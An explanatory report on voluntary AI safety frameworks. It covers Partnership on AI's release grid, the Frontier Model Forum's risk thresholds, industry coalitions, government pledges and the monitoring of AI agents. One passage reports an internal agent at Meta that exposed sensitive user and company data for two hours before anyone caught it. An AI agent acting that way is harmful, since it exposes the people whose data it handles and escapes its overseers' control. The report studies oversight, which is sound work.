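# Voluntary AI safety frameworks written by industry and civil society coalitions

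## Coalitions, frameworks and standards: the terms and the main bodies

Voluntary AI safety frameworks are documents that describe how to develop, test, release and monitor AI models, and no law requires anyone to follow them. Companies write some alone. Many others come from coalitions, which are standing groups of separate organisations (companies, non-profits, universities) that draft shared texts. Most of the field's main bodies started in 2023 or 2024, or first turned to the safety of large models in those years.

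Suppose Meta, the owner of Facebook, is about to release an AI model in December 2026. Meta helped found the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidance on releasing models. Meta also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers that issues reports on severe risks such as help with biological weapons. In February 2026 it became a top-tier sponsor of the Coalition for Secure AI, which writes guidance on protecting AI systems from attackers. MLCommons, an engineering consortium, has a public benchmark that tests models for dangerous answers. In 2023, NIST, the US standards agency, published a risk management framework for AI, and the International Organization for Standardization published a standard on managing AI. Meta has also signed a one-page accord at the White House, whose signatories agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026,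 *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets duties for companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Unlike these two binding laws, the other frameworks and standards are voluntary, and much of their content overlaps, though the wording differs. Lee, the chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, complained that students who ask which AI security framework to follow "get different answers from their respected sources".

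### Foundation models and frontier models

Most of these texts concern foundation models, which are AI models that are trained on broad data and that others can use to build many applications. EU law calls them "general-purpose AI models", and the Partnership on AI has often called them "large-scale models". One foundation model can support a chatbot, a bank's help desk and a hospital's note-taking software at once, so a flaw in it can affect all three. *PAI Is Collaboratively Developing Shared Protocols for Large-Scale AI Model Safety*, an April 2023 announcement, explains that the Partnership's staff chose to start with release decisions because one model can support so many applications.

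A frontier model is a foundation model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Applying that definition requires a cut-off, and Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* provides one. A general-purpose model counts if it outperforms, on a range of ordinary benchmarks or tests of dangerous capability, every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. In December 2026, for example, a model has to beat only the models that were already in wide use in December 2025. Several developers can therefore qualify at once, including some that are months behind the leader. The Forum uses the definition to decide who may join and made it broad on purpose. An odd side effect is that a model can stop counting as frontier without becoming any less dangerous, because a better one has been in wide use for 12 months.

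### Five kinds of text

The texts Meta deals with differ in who writes them, how specific they are and what happens to a company that ignores them. The difference in specificity is easiest to see by comparing how each kind of text, from the loosest to the strictest, states the idea that developers should be careful with their strongest models.

A statement of principles sets out general ideas. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British organisation that hosts policy discussions, published the Dumfries House Principles, which grew out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles convened in September. One theme is "prudence at the frontier", a phrase that doesn't specify anything a release manager could check. According to the foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system". The announcement names people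 from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies as contributors but lists no signatories.

A safety protocol, such as the Partnership on AI's guidance, is a list of practices to follow at given stages of developing, releasing and running a model. Being prudent now means testing a model before release, looking for risks and reducing them, monitoring the model in use, and being ready to halt the release.

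A risk management framework is a procedure for identifying, measuring, treating and reviewing risks. It requires a developer to decide in advance which dangers to measure, what results would be unacceptable, and who must act if they occur. Each organisation makes these decisions for itself. A frontier AI framework is a document in which a single developer publishes its decisions for severe risks from its frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum has put much of its effort into these documents.

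A technical standard sets requirements, such as which tests to run, under which conditions, and which records to keep, that are precise enough for an outsider to check whether they were followed. A law makes some of these requirements compulsory and gives an authority the power to punish violations.

| Kind of text | Usual authors | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | Conveners, charities, civil society groups, international bodies | Embarrassment at most |
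| Safety protocol | Coalitions | Criticism from peers, press and campaigners |
| Risk management framework | Government agencies and coalitions; single developers for their own frontier AI frameworks | Criticism, or a penalty where a law holds the company to its published framework |
| Technical standard | Standards bodies, by consensus of their members | A failed audit, a lost certificate or a lost contract |
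| Law | Legislatures | Fines and orders from a regulator or court |

A document's name is a poor guide to what kind of document it is. Ditchley calls its principles "a framework", and most people in this field use that word for almost everything. A document's standing can also change while its text stays the same. Many standards from OASIS Open, which hosts the Coalition for Secure AI, are later ratified by official standards bodies or appear in government purchasing rules, according to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026). Suppliers who want a government contract may then have little choice about following the standards.

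### The coalitions

The Partnership on AI is multistakeholder, meaning that companies, civil society and academics all take part in the drafting. According to Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, AI researchers from Apple, Amazon, Google and DeepMind, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft set it up in late 2016, and six board members from non-profits joined only in 2017. The bylaws now require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and by 2023 more than 100 organisations had become partners. Philanthropies and companies both fund it. According to Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the main corporate funding is general support that donors cannot earmark, and directors do not decide the substance of individual projects. These rules make it hard for a funder to steer a particular recommendation, but they do less to limit the influence a company has because it can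 stop funding the organisation.

Partnership on AI's *About Us* describes the organization as "not a trade group". The Frontier Model Forum is closer to one. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and it announced Amazon and Meta as members in May 2024. Under the criteria in its *Membership*, member firms must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, and support the Forum financially for at least three years. Member fees fund the Forum. According to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, its revenue was about $3 million in the 2025 financial year, a small sum for firms of this size, and its board had one person from each of the six members.

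Their tax status reflects the difference. The Partnership is a 501(c)(3), the US category for charities, and the Forum is a 501(c)(6), the category for business leagues. The Forum states that it does not lobby, but it does answer US agencies' requests for comment, and Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists testimony for a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026.

The Coalition for Secure AI focuses more narrowly on keeping attackers from stealing, corrupting or hijacking AI systems. The Coalition for Secure AI (2024) announced its launch on 18 July 2024, with Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, Nvidia and PayPal as its leading sponsors. By February 2026 it had more than 40 partner organisations. OASIS Open describes it as "multi-stakeholder", which fits its working groups, where experts from government and academia contribute, better than it fits its funders. All ten premier sponsors named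 when Meta joined, including Meta, are businesses.

MLCommons builds tests for AI systems. Engineers and researchers from Baidu, Google, Harvard, Stanford and Berkeley began meeting in 2018 to create MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for machine learning performance. MLCommons launched in December 2020 and added a working group on AI risk in November 2023, according to the history in its *Our Five Key Principles*. That group's benchmark, AILuminate, consists of prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in 12 categories, from violent crime to unqualified medical advice. The group wants non-experts to be able to use the scores when they buy AI products or negotiate policy.

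Dues from more than 125 members fund the consortium. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists a price of $90,000 a year for large companies, plus another $90,000 on joining. These rates predate an increase in June 2025. Academics join free and can vote, while large non-profits and government bodies pay the same as large companies but cannot vote. Anyone can join the risk group, including non-members.

Civil society groups also write texts without companies. In May 2018 Amnesty International and Access Now, a digital rights group, led the drafting of the Toronto Declaration, which applies human rights law on equality and discrimination to machine learning. Alliances like this one tend to form around a single text, so they often have no joint budget or membership fee. Companies can't veto what these alliances write, but the drafters also lack the companies' knowledge of how the models behave. Some civil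 society groups also work within bodies that include companies. For example, the American Civil Liberties Union sat on the committee that guided the Partnership on AI's protocol.

Google helped found the Partnership and the Forum and was a founding sponsor of the Coalition for Secure AI. Its engineers attended the first MLPerf meetings, and Peter Mattson, the president of MLCommons, works at Google, according to MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability*. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are involved in these groups nearly as often. Because of this overlap, recommendations of the same practice by several coalitions are not independent evidence of its value.

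### Pledges that governments broker

A coalition text has many drafters, and any developer can adopt it, usually without signing anything. In a brokered pledge, officials approach particular companies, and each company makes a commitment to the government in its own name. The Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024).

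The current American example of a voluntary framework is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that the accord is one page long and provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce it. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, interpreted it as a decision to stick with self-regulation.

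The two sorts of text are easy to tell apart in principle but often overlap in practice, partly because a one-page pledge leaves nearly all the details to the companies. Stan reported that by December the signatories, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, had set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Similarly, in 2023, Partnership on AI staff welcomed the White House commitments in *Prioritizing Safety and Responsibility* and offered their own drafting process, which included civil society and academics, as a way to turn the promises into working rules.

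A plan for a government-backed body can also become a plan for a private one. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a standards body with federal oversight. When a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, they planned to set one up without the government, according to The Information's reporting as relayed by Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Other bodies involve both government and private groups from the start. NIST created a consortium on AI safety in 2024, and the members listed by NIST (2024) include Meta and Microsoft alongside the National Fair Housing Alliance and MLCommons. The Frontier Model Forum, itself a coalition, also joined this government-run consortium.

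The distinction still matters because a company that breaks a promise to a president displeases someone with power over its contracts and regulation, while ignoring coalition guidance mostly displeases its peers.

### Why anyone writes these texts

Voluntary frameworks can be written faster than laws. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT was released in between, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models to a bill that had not been designed around them. The Partnership on AI formed its steering committee in December 2022 and scheduled a public draft of its protocol for October 2023, ten months later. It could move faster partly because it asked for less, and people have little reason to fight a clause that cannot hurt them. The Partnership presented its protocol as a complement to regulation, not a replacement.

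The next reason is that, before a release, the developer is often the only one who has run the model at length and knows which safeguards broke. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in frontier models. An outside regulator would have struggled to list those topics, let alone supply the information. But companies do not know everything that matters. A fund that the Forum supports paid for a 322-question test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to find out whether a model could help someone through laboratory work on viruses. The Forum counts the test among the fund's main results.

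Caution also costs money, and no company wants to bear that cost alone. Say two developers have similar models ready and thorough testing takes two months. If only one tests, its rival has two months to win customers first, but if both test, neither loses ground. A shared text gives each some reason to expect the same restraint from the other. The Forum's entry rules help a little by requiring members to show that they have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". The word "may" means that members need only have a process that could stop a release, and no outsider can make them use it. The rule also doesn't apply to developers that never joined.

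Companies also have a less flattering motive, since an industry with a respectable framework can argue that it needs no law. The White House accord fits that reading, as Basu found in it only a vague reference to future "laws or regulations". But Stan noted that Bill Gates had said the week before the accord that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

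## Release guidance by model and release type: Partnership on AI's protocol

*PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* sets out individual tasks for model providers, meaning organisations that train foundation models. This detail matters because how far a voluntary text can replace a law depends partly on how much it would require of a company. Partnership on AI published the guidance on 24 October 2023, shortly before the British government's summit on AI safety, and expanded it in November 2024. More than 40 institutions took part in the drafting.

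The protocol contains 22 guidelines, but most providers would need only some of them. A provider selects its type of model and planned type of release on the Partnership's website and gets a checklist for that combination. Each guideline on the checklist has baseline practices, recommended practices that go further, or both. Even the baseline practices are voluntary, since Partnership on AI defines them as "suggested minimum practices to meet the guidance".

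### The risks it covers

The Partnership sorts risks in two ways, one of which is by where they come from. A model risk, such as bias in the training data, lies in the foundation model itself. An application risk appears when people build products on the model or use it. If a bank's loan assistant gives customers wrong answers, that is an application risk, even if the bank didn't change the model.

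The other distinction is how much people know about the risks. Known risks have reasonably good evidence behind them, while nobody has repeatedly observed or thoroughly studied speculative risks. The Partnership plots 16 harms on a square that combines the two distinctions. They include hallucination, hate speech, automated surveillance, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and poor treatment of the workers who label training data.

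Providers are responsible for model risks and for some application risks. They reduce the application risks through steps such as labelling synthetic media and writing instructions for developers who build on the model. The map doesn't rate harms by likelihood or severity, and a harm's position on it doesn't change anyone's checklist. It also has no entry for a model that escapes human control, although the Partnership notes that the map is incomplete.

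### The grid

The checklists come from a grid of three model types and four release types. Specialised models, such as a music generator, do one narrow task and have little potential for harm elsewhere. Advanced models include chatbots, models that generate text, images, audio or video that people could mistake for real, and narrow models for high-consequence fields such as biology. Frontier models, which the Partnership also calls "paradigm-shifting", go well beyond the current state of the art.

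In an open release, anyone can obtain the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training and needs to run. In a restricted release, people use the model through the provider's app or through an API, which lets other software send it requests. The provider keeps the weights and can cut users off. A research release demonstrates an idea and would need much more work before anyone could sell it. In closed development, only the organisation and a few outside testers can use the model.

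The number of guidelines in each combination is as follows.

| Model type | Open | Restricted | Research | Closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised | 10 | 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Advanced | 19 | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| Frontier | No checklist | 22 | 13 | 8 |

A provider that can't decide which of two model types fits its model should pick the more capable one. After a major update, such as adding video to a text model or connecting it to live databases, the provider should go through the guidelines again.

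The Partnership says its guidelines become more extensive "for more capable models and more available release types". The number of guidelines supports the claim about capability better than the claim about availability. An advanced model gets 19 guidelines whether its release is open or restricted, and a specialised model gets one fewer for an open release than for a restricted one. The missing guideline concerns letting outsiders inspect the model, which they can do anyway if they have the weights.

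In the restricted column, outside inspection is a baseline practice for specialised models but only a recommended one for advanced models, so the maker of a music generator faces a higher minimum than the maker of a chatbot. It's hard to see why, and the difference may just be a mistake.

### The 22 guidelines

All 22 guidelines appear below by stage, with the ones that apply to three of the combinations of model and release type. The Partnership treats the societal guidelines as applying throughout a model's life.

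| Stage | Guideline | Frontier, restricted | Frontier, closed | Advanced, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Scan for new risks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research and development | Develop and release in small steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Research and development | Find security weaknesses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Research and development | Write a "Pre-Systems Card" | Yes | No | No |
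| Research and development | Set up risk management | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-deployment | Test the model internally | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-deployment | Arrange external evaluation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pre-deployment | Red-team the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pre-deployment | Publish a report and "key ingredient list" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pre-deployment | Document the model for other developers | Yes | No | Yes |
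| Pre-deployment | Restrict unsafe uses | Yes | No | Yes |
| Post-deployment | Monitor the model in use | Yes | No | Yes |
| Post-deployment | Report incidents | Yes | No | Yes |
| Post-deployment | Set rules for retiring the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Post-deployment | Help develop transparency reporting | Yes | No | Yes |
| Societal impact | Support third-party inspection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Societal impact | Source labour responsibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
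| Societal impact | Check effects on human rights | Yes | No | Yes |
| Societal impact | Open feedback channels | Yes | No | Yes |
| Societal impact | Measure environmental impact | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Societal impact | Disclose synthetic content | Yes | No | Yes |
| Societal impact | Disclose severe labour market risks | Yes | No | No |

A provider writes the Pre-Systems Card before research on a model begins. The card covers the planned approach to training data, the tests and safety evaluations, and the development team. Many companies already publish system cards, which describe a finished model. If the earlier card were also public, readers could check whether the company ran the tests it had planned. But the baseline practices don't include publishing it. The provider must submit the card to regulators only where they require it. The protocol only recommends showing it to independent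 experts and writing a "safety case", an argument for why the model is safe enough to develop.

To develop in small steps, a provider forecasts what the model will be able to do, builds a smaller version, tests it, fixes what went wrong and revises the forecast. The provider then tries the model in a limited setting before a full release.

For external evaluation, the November 2024 edition of Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* recommends that providers give outside researchers controlled access before release, consult independent auditors, adapt release plans to the findings, and document the results. Evaluators of frontier models should also get "sufficient model access, computational resources, and time", though the provider decides how much time is sufficient. The Partnership admits in a note that robust third-party auditing is still "an open challenge".

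In red-teaming, testers attack a model to find its flaws. Choosing outside testers who are independent enough to be frank is a recommended practice for advanced models and a baseline practice for frontier models.

The labour guideline appears on every checklist and comes closest of any in the protocol to setting a measurable minimum. Providers should pay the people who label data and check outputs more than their local living wage, or hire contractors who do. The guideline on labour markets is much looser. The provider decides, after consulting experts and affected communities, how severe the expected damage to jobs must be before it has to disclose anything.

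### Three releases compared

A developer might build a frontier model, use it only internally for three months, and then sell access through an API. That same year, it might also publish the weights of an older chatbot.

During the three closed months, eight guidelines apply. The Partnership doesn't explain each difference, but most of the omissions make sense. A model that no outsider can use needs no terms of use or instructions for other developers. Three guidelines apply to closed frontier models but not to closed advanced models: developing in small steps, red-teaming and measuring environmental impact. All three concern what happens while a company is still building the model.

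Dropping monitoring is harder to defend, because closed models can do damage. The Partnership's 2024 edition describes this category as covering models "directly integrated into products without public release". Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Srikumar led the work on the guidance and runs the Partnership's AI safety programme.

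In a phased rollout, the provider is supposed to select its current stage and return to the grid as its plans progress. The developer therefore starts with the closed checklist and moves to the restricted checklist when it starts selling access, at which point 14 more guidelines apply. One of them is the Pre-Systems Card, which should have come before the research. Because the closed checklist doesn't include the card, the developer first sees it long after that research.

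The Partnership may not have intended this. On its website, the closed frontier entry has the text of the Pre-Systems Card under the heading for security weaknesses. The Partnership on AI checklist for closed frontier models from November 2024 restores the security text but omits the card, and the box that should define closed development contains the definition of restricted access. So a provider will see the card only if it reads the website entry.

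Nineteen guidelines apply to the older chatbot. The three that don't apply cover small steps, the Pre-Systems Card and labour markets. All three deal with effects that are hard to foresee, and a company knows its older chatbot fairly well.

The checklist for an advanced model in restricted release has the same 19 headings, but the practices under them differ a lot. If the developer kept the chatbot behind an API, it would verify users' eligibility, limit how many requests they send and filter content. With open weights, it instead publishes a licence that prohibits harmful uses and builds in safety features that are hard to remove. Monitoring is limited to collecting user feedback, for instance from public forums and GitHub, the code-sharing site. The developer can stop hosting the model or change the licence, but it can't switch off copies people already have. To partly make up for this,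 it must test before release whether others could remove the safety features by fine-tuning (training the model further), a test that the checklist for a restricted advanced model doesn't include.

### Why frontier models have no open checklist

For open frontier models, the protocol gives no guidelines and only advises providers to "initially err towards staged rollouts and restricted access" until they have confidence in their risk management. Restricted release is therefore the widest release that the Partnership currently supports for frontier models, which is why all 22 guidelines apply to it. Several of these guidelines also wouldn't work in an open release. For example, a provider can't suspend a model for repairs once thousands of people have copies of it.

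*Governing Open Foundation Models*, a 2023 policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, summarised this as "recommending against open release for the most capable foundation models". The summary is right about the effect but omits the word "initially". The Partnership adds that open access may become viable later if providers demonstrate adequate safeguards, but it doesn't describe what would be adequate or who would judge.

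Open Future's *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* comments on a policy brief that favours supporting open models because of their benefits to society. The commentary focuses on marginal risk, which is the danger an open model adds to that already posed by closed models or search engines. Partnership on AI bases its advice on uncertainty rather than on this comparison, because the models may have abilities that nobody has tested enough. Yet its *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a submission to a US agency, argues that measures against risk should be "evidence-based" and target identified risks.

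The two positions are compatible up to a point. It is reasonable to ask for evidence before release, because waiting delays public access to the weights by some months, whereas nobody can take back a release that goes wrong. But developers need to know what evidence would be enough, or a delay meant to apply only "initially" could continue indefinitely.

### Dividing the work on open models

Public comments on the 2023 text led the Partnership to look beyond providers. Partnership on AI's *Balancing Safety and Accessibility for Open Foundation Models* describes a workshop on how to reduce the risks of open models and who should do it. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, July 2024) reports the results of a workshop that the Partnership held with GitHub. The value chain is the series of organisations between a model's training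 and its use. In *Advancing responsible practices for open source AI* (2024), GitHub welcomed the report as guidance for those who build, host, adapt and serve open models. GitHub counts some 1.6 million AI repositories on its site, so it had a stake in how heavy hosts' duties would be.

Partnership on AI's November 2024 checklist for open advanced models turned this work into 15 measures to prevent, detect or respond to misuse and accidents. Each measure has one or more main actors, and many also have secondary actors who should support or adapt it.

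**Model adapters** fine-tune an open model for a specific purpose, as Meditron's makers did to turn Meta's Llama into a medical model. They should add safety measures suited to that purpose and keep or strengthen the safeguards they inherit. Further training can weaken those safeguards even when the adapter intends no harm, so the original provider's tests don't show whether the adapted model is safe. Adapters also have a secondary role in filtering training data, evaluating models and writing instructions for others.

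**Hosting services**, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, make models available to others. They could set up a process for handling complaints about models and review a model's documentation before anyone uploads the model. If a host also runs models for users online, it should monitor that use directly. If people download the model and run it themselves, the host can do little more than respond to reports of abuse and make dangerous versions harder to find. Hosts should also warn or suspend users who break the rules and decide in advance when to stop hosting a model.

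**Application developers** build the product that people see. They should filter its outputs, tell users that AI made the content, watch for misuse and give people a way to report incidents. They can often see more of how a model is used than its provider, who can see little of an open model's use after others download it.

The Partnership acknowledges weaknesses in each measure. Reviews before upload could turn a host into a publisher and would poorly suit software that changes every few days. Enforcement depends on logins, so it works better on people who upload models than on people who download them. Licences that prohibit harmful uses clash with open source norms and may drive users to models with fewer safeguards. As of 2024, no one could build a watermark into a language model's weights, and research on safeguards that survive tampering was at an early stage.

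Given the limits the Partnership admits, open models are left with a series of weak safeguards. These can still be worth having, since the first one may be enough to stop a careless user. But they won't stop a skilled attacker who downloads the weights and works alone, as the Partnership largely concedes.

The new checklist's 15 measures also don't include a living wage for data workers, human rights assessments or reporting on environmental impact, all of which were in the 2023 guidelines for open advanced models. These items remain on the website in the older checklist.

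### Who decides that a model is frontier?

The grid's best feature is that it doesn't treat a model's size as a measure of its danger. The usual alternative is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which rules apply. Stanford HAI noted that the EU's AI Act seemed to exempt open models trained with fewer than 10^25 floating-point operations. A small voice-cloning model would fall far below that threshold, but it can help a fraudster impersonate someone's daughter on the phone. In the Partnership's grid, it counts as advanced and gets the same checklist as a chatbot many times its size.

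The great advantage of a compute threshold, though, is that two people who look at the same training run should get roughly the same number. With the grid, the provider classifies its own model, using criteria that two honest companies could interpret differently. For instance, a model counts as frontier if it has "significantly more advanced capabilities" than the state of the art or uses computation that "greatly" exceeds current standards.

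The categories have also dated. In 2023 the Partnership listed GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, as an example of an advanced model, and it named no existing model as frontier. A company that improves its models in modest steps could argue that none of them "significantly" exceeds the last, and so none is frontier. By contrast, another frontier criterion is that the provider lets the model execute commands or act in the real world. As of December 2026, this applies to almost every leading model and to many open ones, and the grid provides no checklist for open models classed as frontier.

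The choice of category matters most to a developer that wants to publish its model's weights. The protocol gives 19 guidelines for an advanced model and allows the release to go ahead, but it advises holding back a frontier model. Developers therefore have a clear incentive to choose the lower category, advanced. Under the protocol, a developer in doubt should choose the higher category, but this rule works only if the developer admits to being in doubt.

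Most of the practices are similarly vague. A provider should test "comprehensively", give "sufficient" access and respond "appropriately", but the guidance sets no test score at which it must delay a release. A provider could follow every baseline practice, find a serious danger, change its plans slightly and still claim to have met the guidance.

There are good arguments for the protocol's flexibility. The Partnership didn't intend it as "a comprehensive set of instructions" and expected others to write more specific guidance. In 2023 the methods for measuring dangerous abilities were immature, and any numerical threshold would probably have been wrong within a year or two. A fixed score can also encourage companies to train for the test. The protocol also has to suit both a university lab with a music model and a company with a billion users.

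These are good reasons not to invent test scores, but they don't apply to every gap. The Partnership could have asked providers to publish which category they chose and why, or how many days outside evaluators had with the model. Providers could disclose this without any advance in measurement, and it would help critics see when a company had judged itself too leniently.

### From models to agents

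In 2023 the Partnership promised regular updates, but it has not revised the guidance since the expansion. The list of the project's publications in Partnership on AI's *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* ends on 26 November 2024. Two years later, the Partnership's home page still listed the guidance among its current resources.

Partnership on AI had turned to agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or making payments. Its *Agents of Change* announced a framework for monitoring them and a new steering committee on AI safety. The three publications listed in its *AI Agents* all date from September 2025. Of these, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* is the closest to the deployment guidance. It covers automated systems that watch an agent as it works and either stop it or call a human when something looks wrong.

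How much of this monitoring an agent needs depends on three things:

- **Stakes:** how serious a failure would be. Writing a CV is low-stakes, while handling someone's financial data is high-stakes.
- **Reversibility:** whether anyone can undo the action. A mistake in a test environment is easy to reverse, unlike a bank transfer or a deleted file.
- **Affordances:** what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that remembers past sessions and chooses its own tools can fail in more ways than one that follows a fixed routine.

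The agent guidance sorts agents better than the grid does. Under the grid, the ability to act in the world can make a model count as frontier, whether it books meeting rooms or moves money. The agent guidance is based on the agent's job, so a company can run two agents on the same model and monitor one much more closely. The company still has to judge how high the stakes are, and the guidance, like the grid, has no numerical cut-offs.

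Srikumar and Nguyen, writing in July 2026, note that the share of agents' tools that directly edit files, run code or carry out transactions rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They say the sorting is necessary because recording every step of every agent would cost too much, and people would have to review the alarms. They advise monitoring the riskiest uses most heavily. They point to Anthropic, which cut the extra computation for its real-time safety filters from 23% to about 1% by checking all traffic quickly and analyzing only the few suspicious cases more intensively.

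Srikumar and Nguyen agree with critics that companies should limit what agents can do in the first place, for example by confining them to a sealed test environment, but argue that such limits only stop failures that someone predicted. They also want a common format for records of what an agent did, including which tools it used and which data it saw. According to Partnership on AI, its report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* found that the software frameworks in use today don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. A company that wanted to follow the agent guidance now might have to build part of the record-keeping itself.

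## Frontier risk management: hazards, thresholds and safeguards

Under the Partnership on AI's deployment guidance, a developer tests its model before release, but no particular result would stop the release. Risk management can close that gap by having the developer decide beforehand which results would be unacceptable.

### General risk management

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For a bank that wants an AI assistant to help its staff decide on loans, governing means naming the people who answer for the assistant and writing the policies they follow. Mapping means working out who will use the assistant and who its mistakes could harm. Measuring means testing how often it is wrong and whether it is wrong more often about some groups of customers. Managing means ranking the problems, fixing or accepting each one, and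 keeping watch. NIST's playbook for the govern function cites works on fair lending and AI hiring tools, so the loan assistant is a fairly typical case.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, like the older ISO standards for quality and information security. An organisation following it sets a policy and objectives for its use of AI, assesses the risks, applies controls, audits itself, corrects the problems it finds and repeats the process. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does this. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, not whether any particular model is safe.

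Both methods leave the organisation to decide how much risk is too much, and both work best when it can learn from its mistakes. The bank can count bad loan decisions, compensate customers and correct the assistant, but learning from mistakes is not an acceptable way to manage the risk of biological weapons.

In a June 2025 report on risks and thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum argues that conventional risk management may be inadequate for the most severe harms from AI. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident from records of how often components fail, but AI developers have no such records and rely heavily on expert opinion. A general-purpose model also has countless uses, unlike a reactor, which has one purpose. Much of the worry about AI concerns deliberate misuse rather than the unintended failures that aviation safety mostly deals with. The knowledge that helps a model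 design vaccines can also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Developers must also prepare for abilities that no model has yet.

These are good reasons to add to the general methods, but not to drop them. While NIST was still developing its framework, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) wrote guidance on catastrophic risks for use alongside it. Frontier AI frameworks also fit NIST's four functions quite well. Their main addition is a commitment of the form "if the model can do this, we will do that before going further".

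### From the Seoul commitments to shared guidance

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed later that year. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote an early explanation of the idea. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to develop and publish their own frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

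The promise led peers and governments to expect a practice that a few laboratories had already adopted. By April 2025, 12 major developers had published frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same 12 companies that December, so growth had stopped, at least for a while.

The frameworks had a similar outline, but companies carried them out in different ways. In April 2025 the Frontier Model Forum began a series of technical reports on how to put the frameworks into practice. It published four that year, on testing for dangerous abilities, choosing risks and thresholds, safeguards, and outside assessment. A fifth, on advanced cyber risks, came out in February 2026. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream*, this work draws on the experience of member firms and advice from researchers and policymakers.

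The reports mostly describe what members do or are considering, which keeps them practical because a company has already tried much of what they contain. But people can easily mistake the habits of six companies for the field's standard of good practice before anyone has shown that they are good enough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that the practices it covers are not "prescribed standards", since none exist yet.

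### Choosing a risk and describing the path to harm

In this example, a developer has trained a new model and wants to sell API access to it, but worries that it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer and its test results are invented, but the steps come from the Forum's reports.

The developer first decides whether the danger belongs in its frontier AI framework at all. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features of risks that do:

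- The model adds marginal risk beyond that of existing tools.
- The harm could be severe and large, such as serious injury to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could come too quickly for anyone to react, or be impossible to undo.

A biological attack has the second and fourth features, and whether it has the first and third depends on the model. Biased lending can hurt many people, but there is usually time to correct it, so it falls under ordinary risk management. As of June 2025, every member of the Forum covered at least two of three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and AI systems that act against human intentions or automate AI research.

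The next step is threat modelling, a method from cybersecurity and national security for working out who might do harm and how. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how a model might contribute, or start from the model's abilities and ask what harm they might lead to. The Forum recommends both. Developers consult biologists, run tabletop exercises and study how earlier technologies changed what attackers could do.

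In the example, the analysts settle on a small group with some money and basic scientific training but no experience with pathogens. The group would have to choose an agent, obtain materials and equipment, produce the agent and release it. The analysts then look for bottlenecks, where the group would probably fail today. Laboratory skill is an obvious candidate, because written instructions leave out a lot of what an experienced scientist knows.

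Risk assessments depend heavily on the choice of attacker. A student might get a lot of help from a model that is no help to a trained virologist, but might lack the skill to use one that helps the virologist design something new.

### Setting the threshold

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework requires more scrutiny or stronger safeguards. By May 2025, the companies had largely converged on a common idea for biology thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* calls it "non-expert uplift", meaning that the model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat, compared with other resources available to them.

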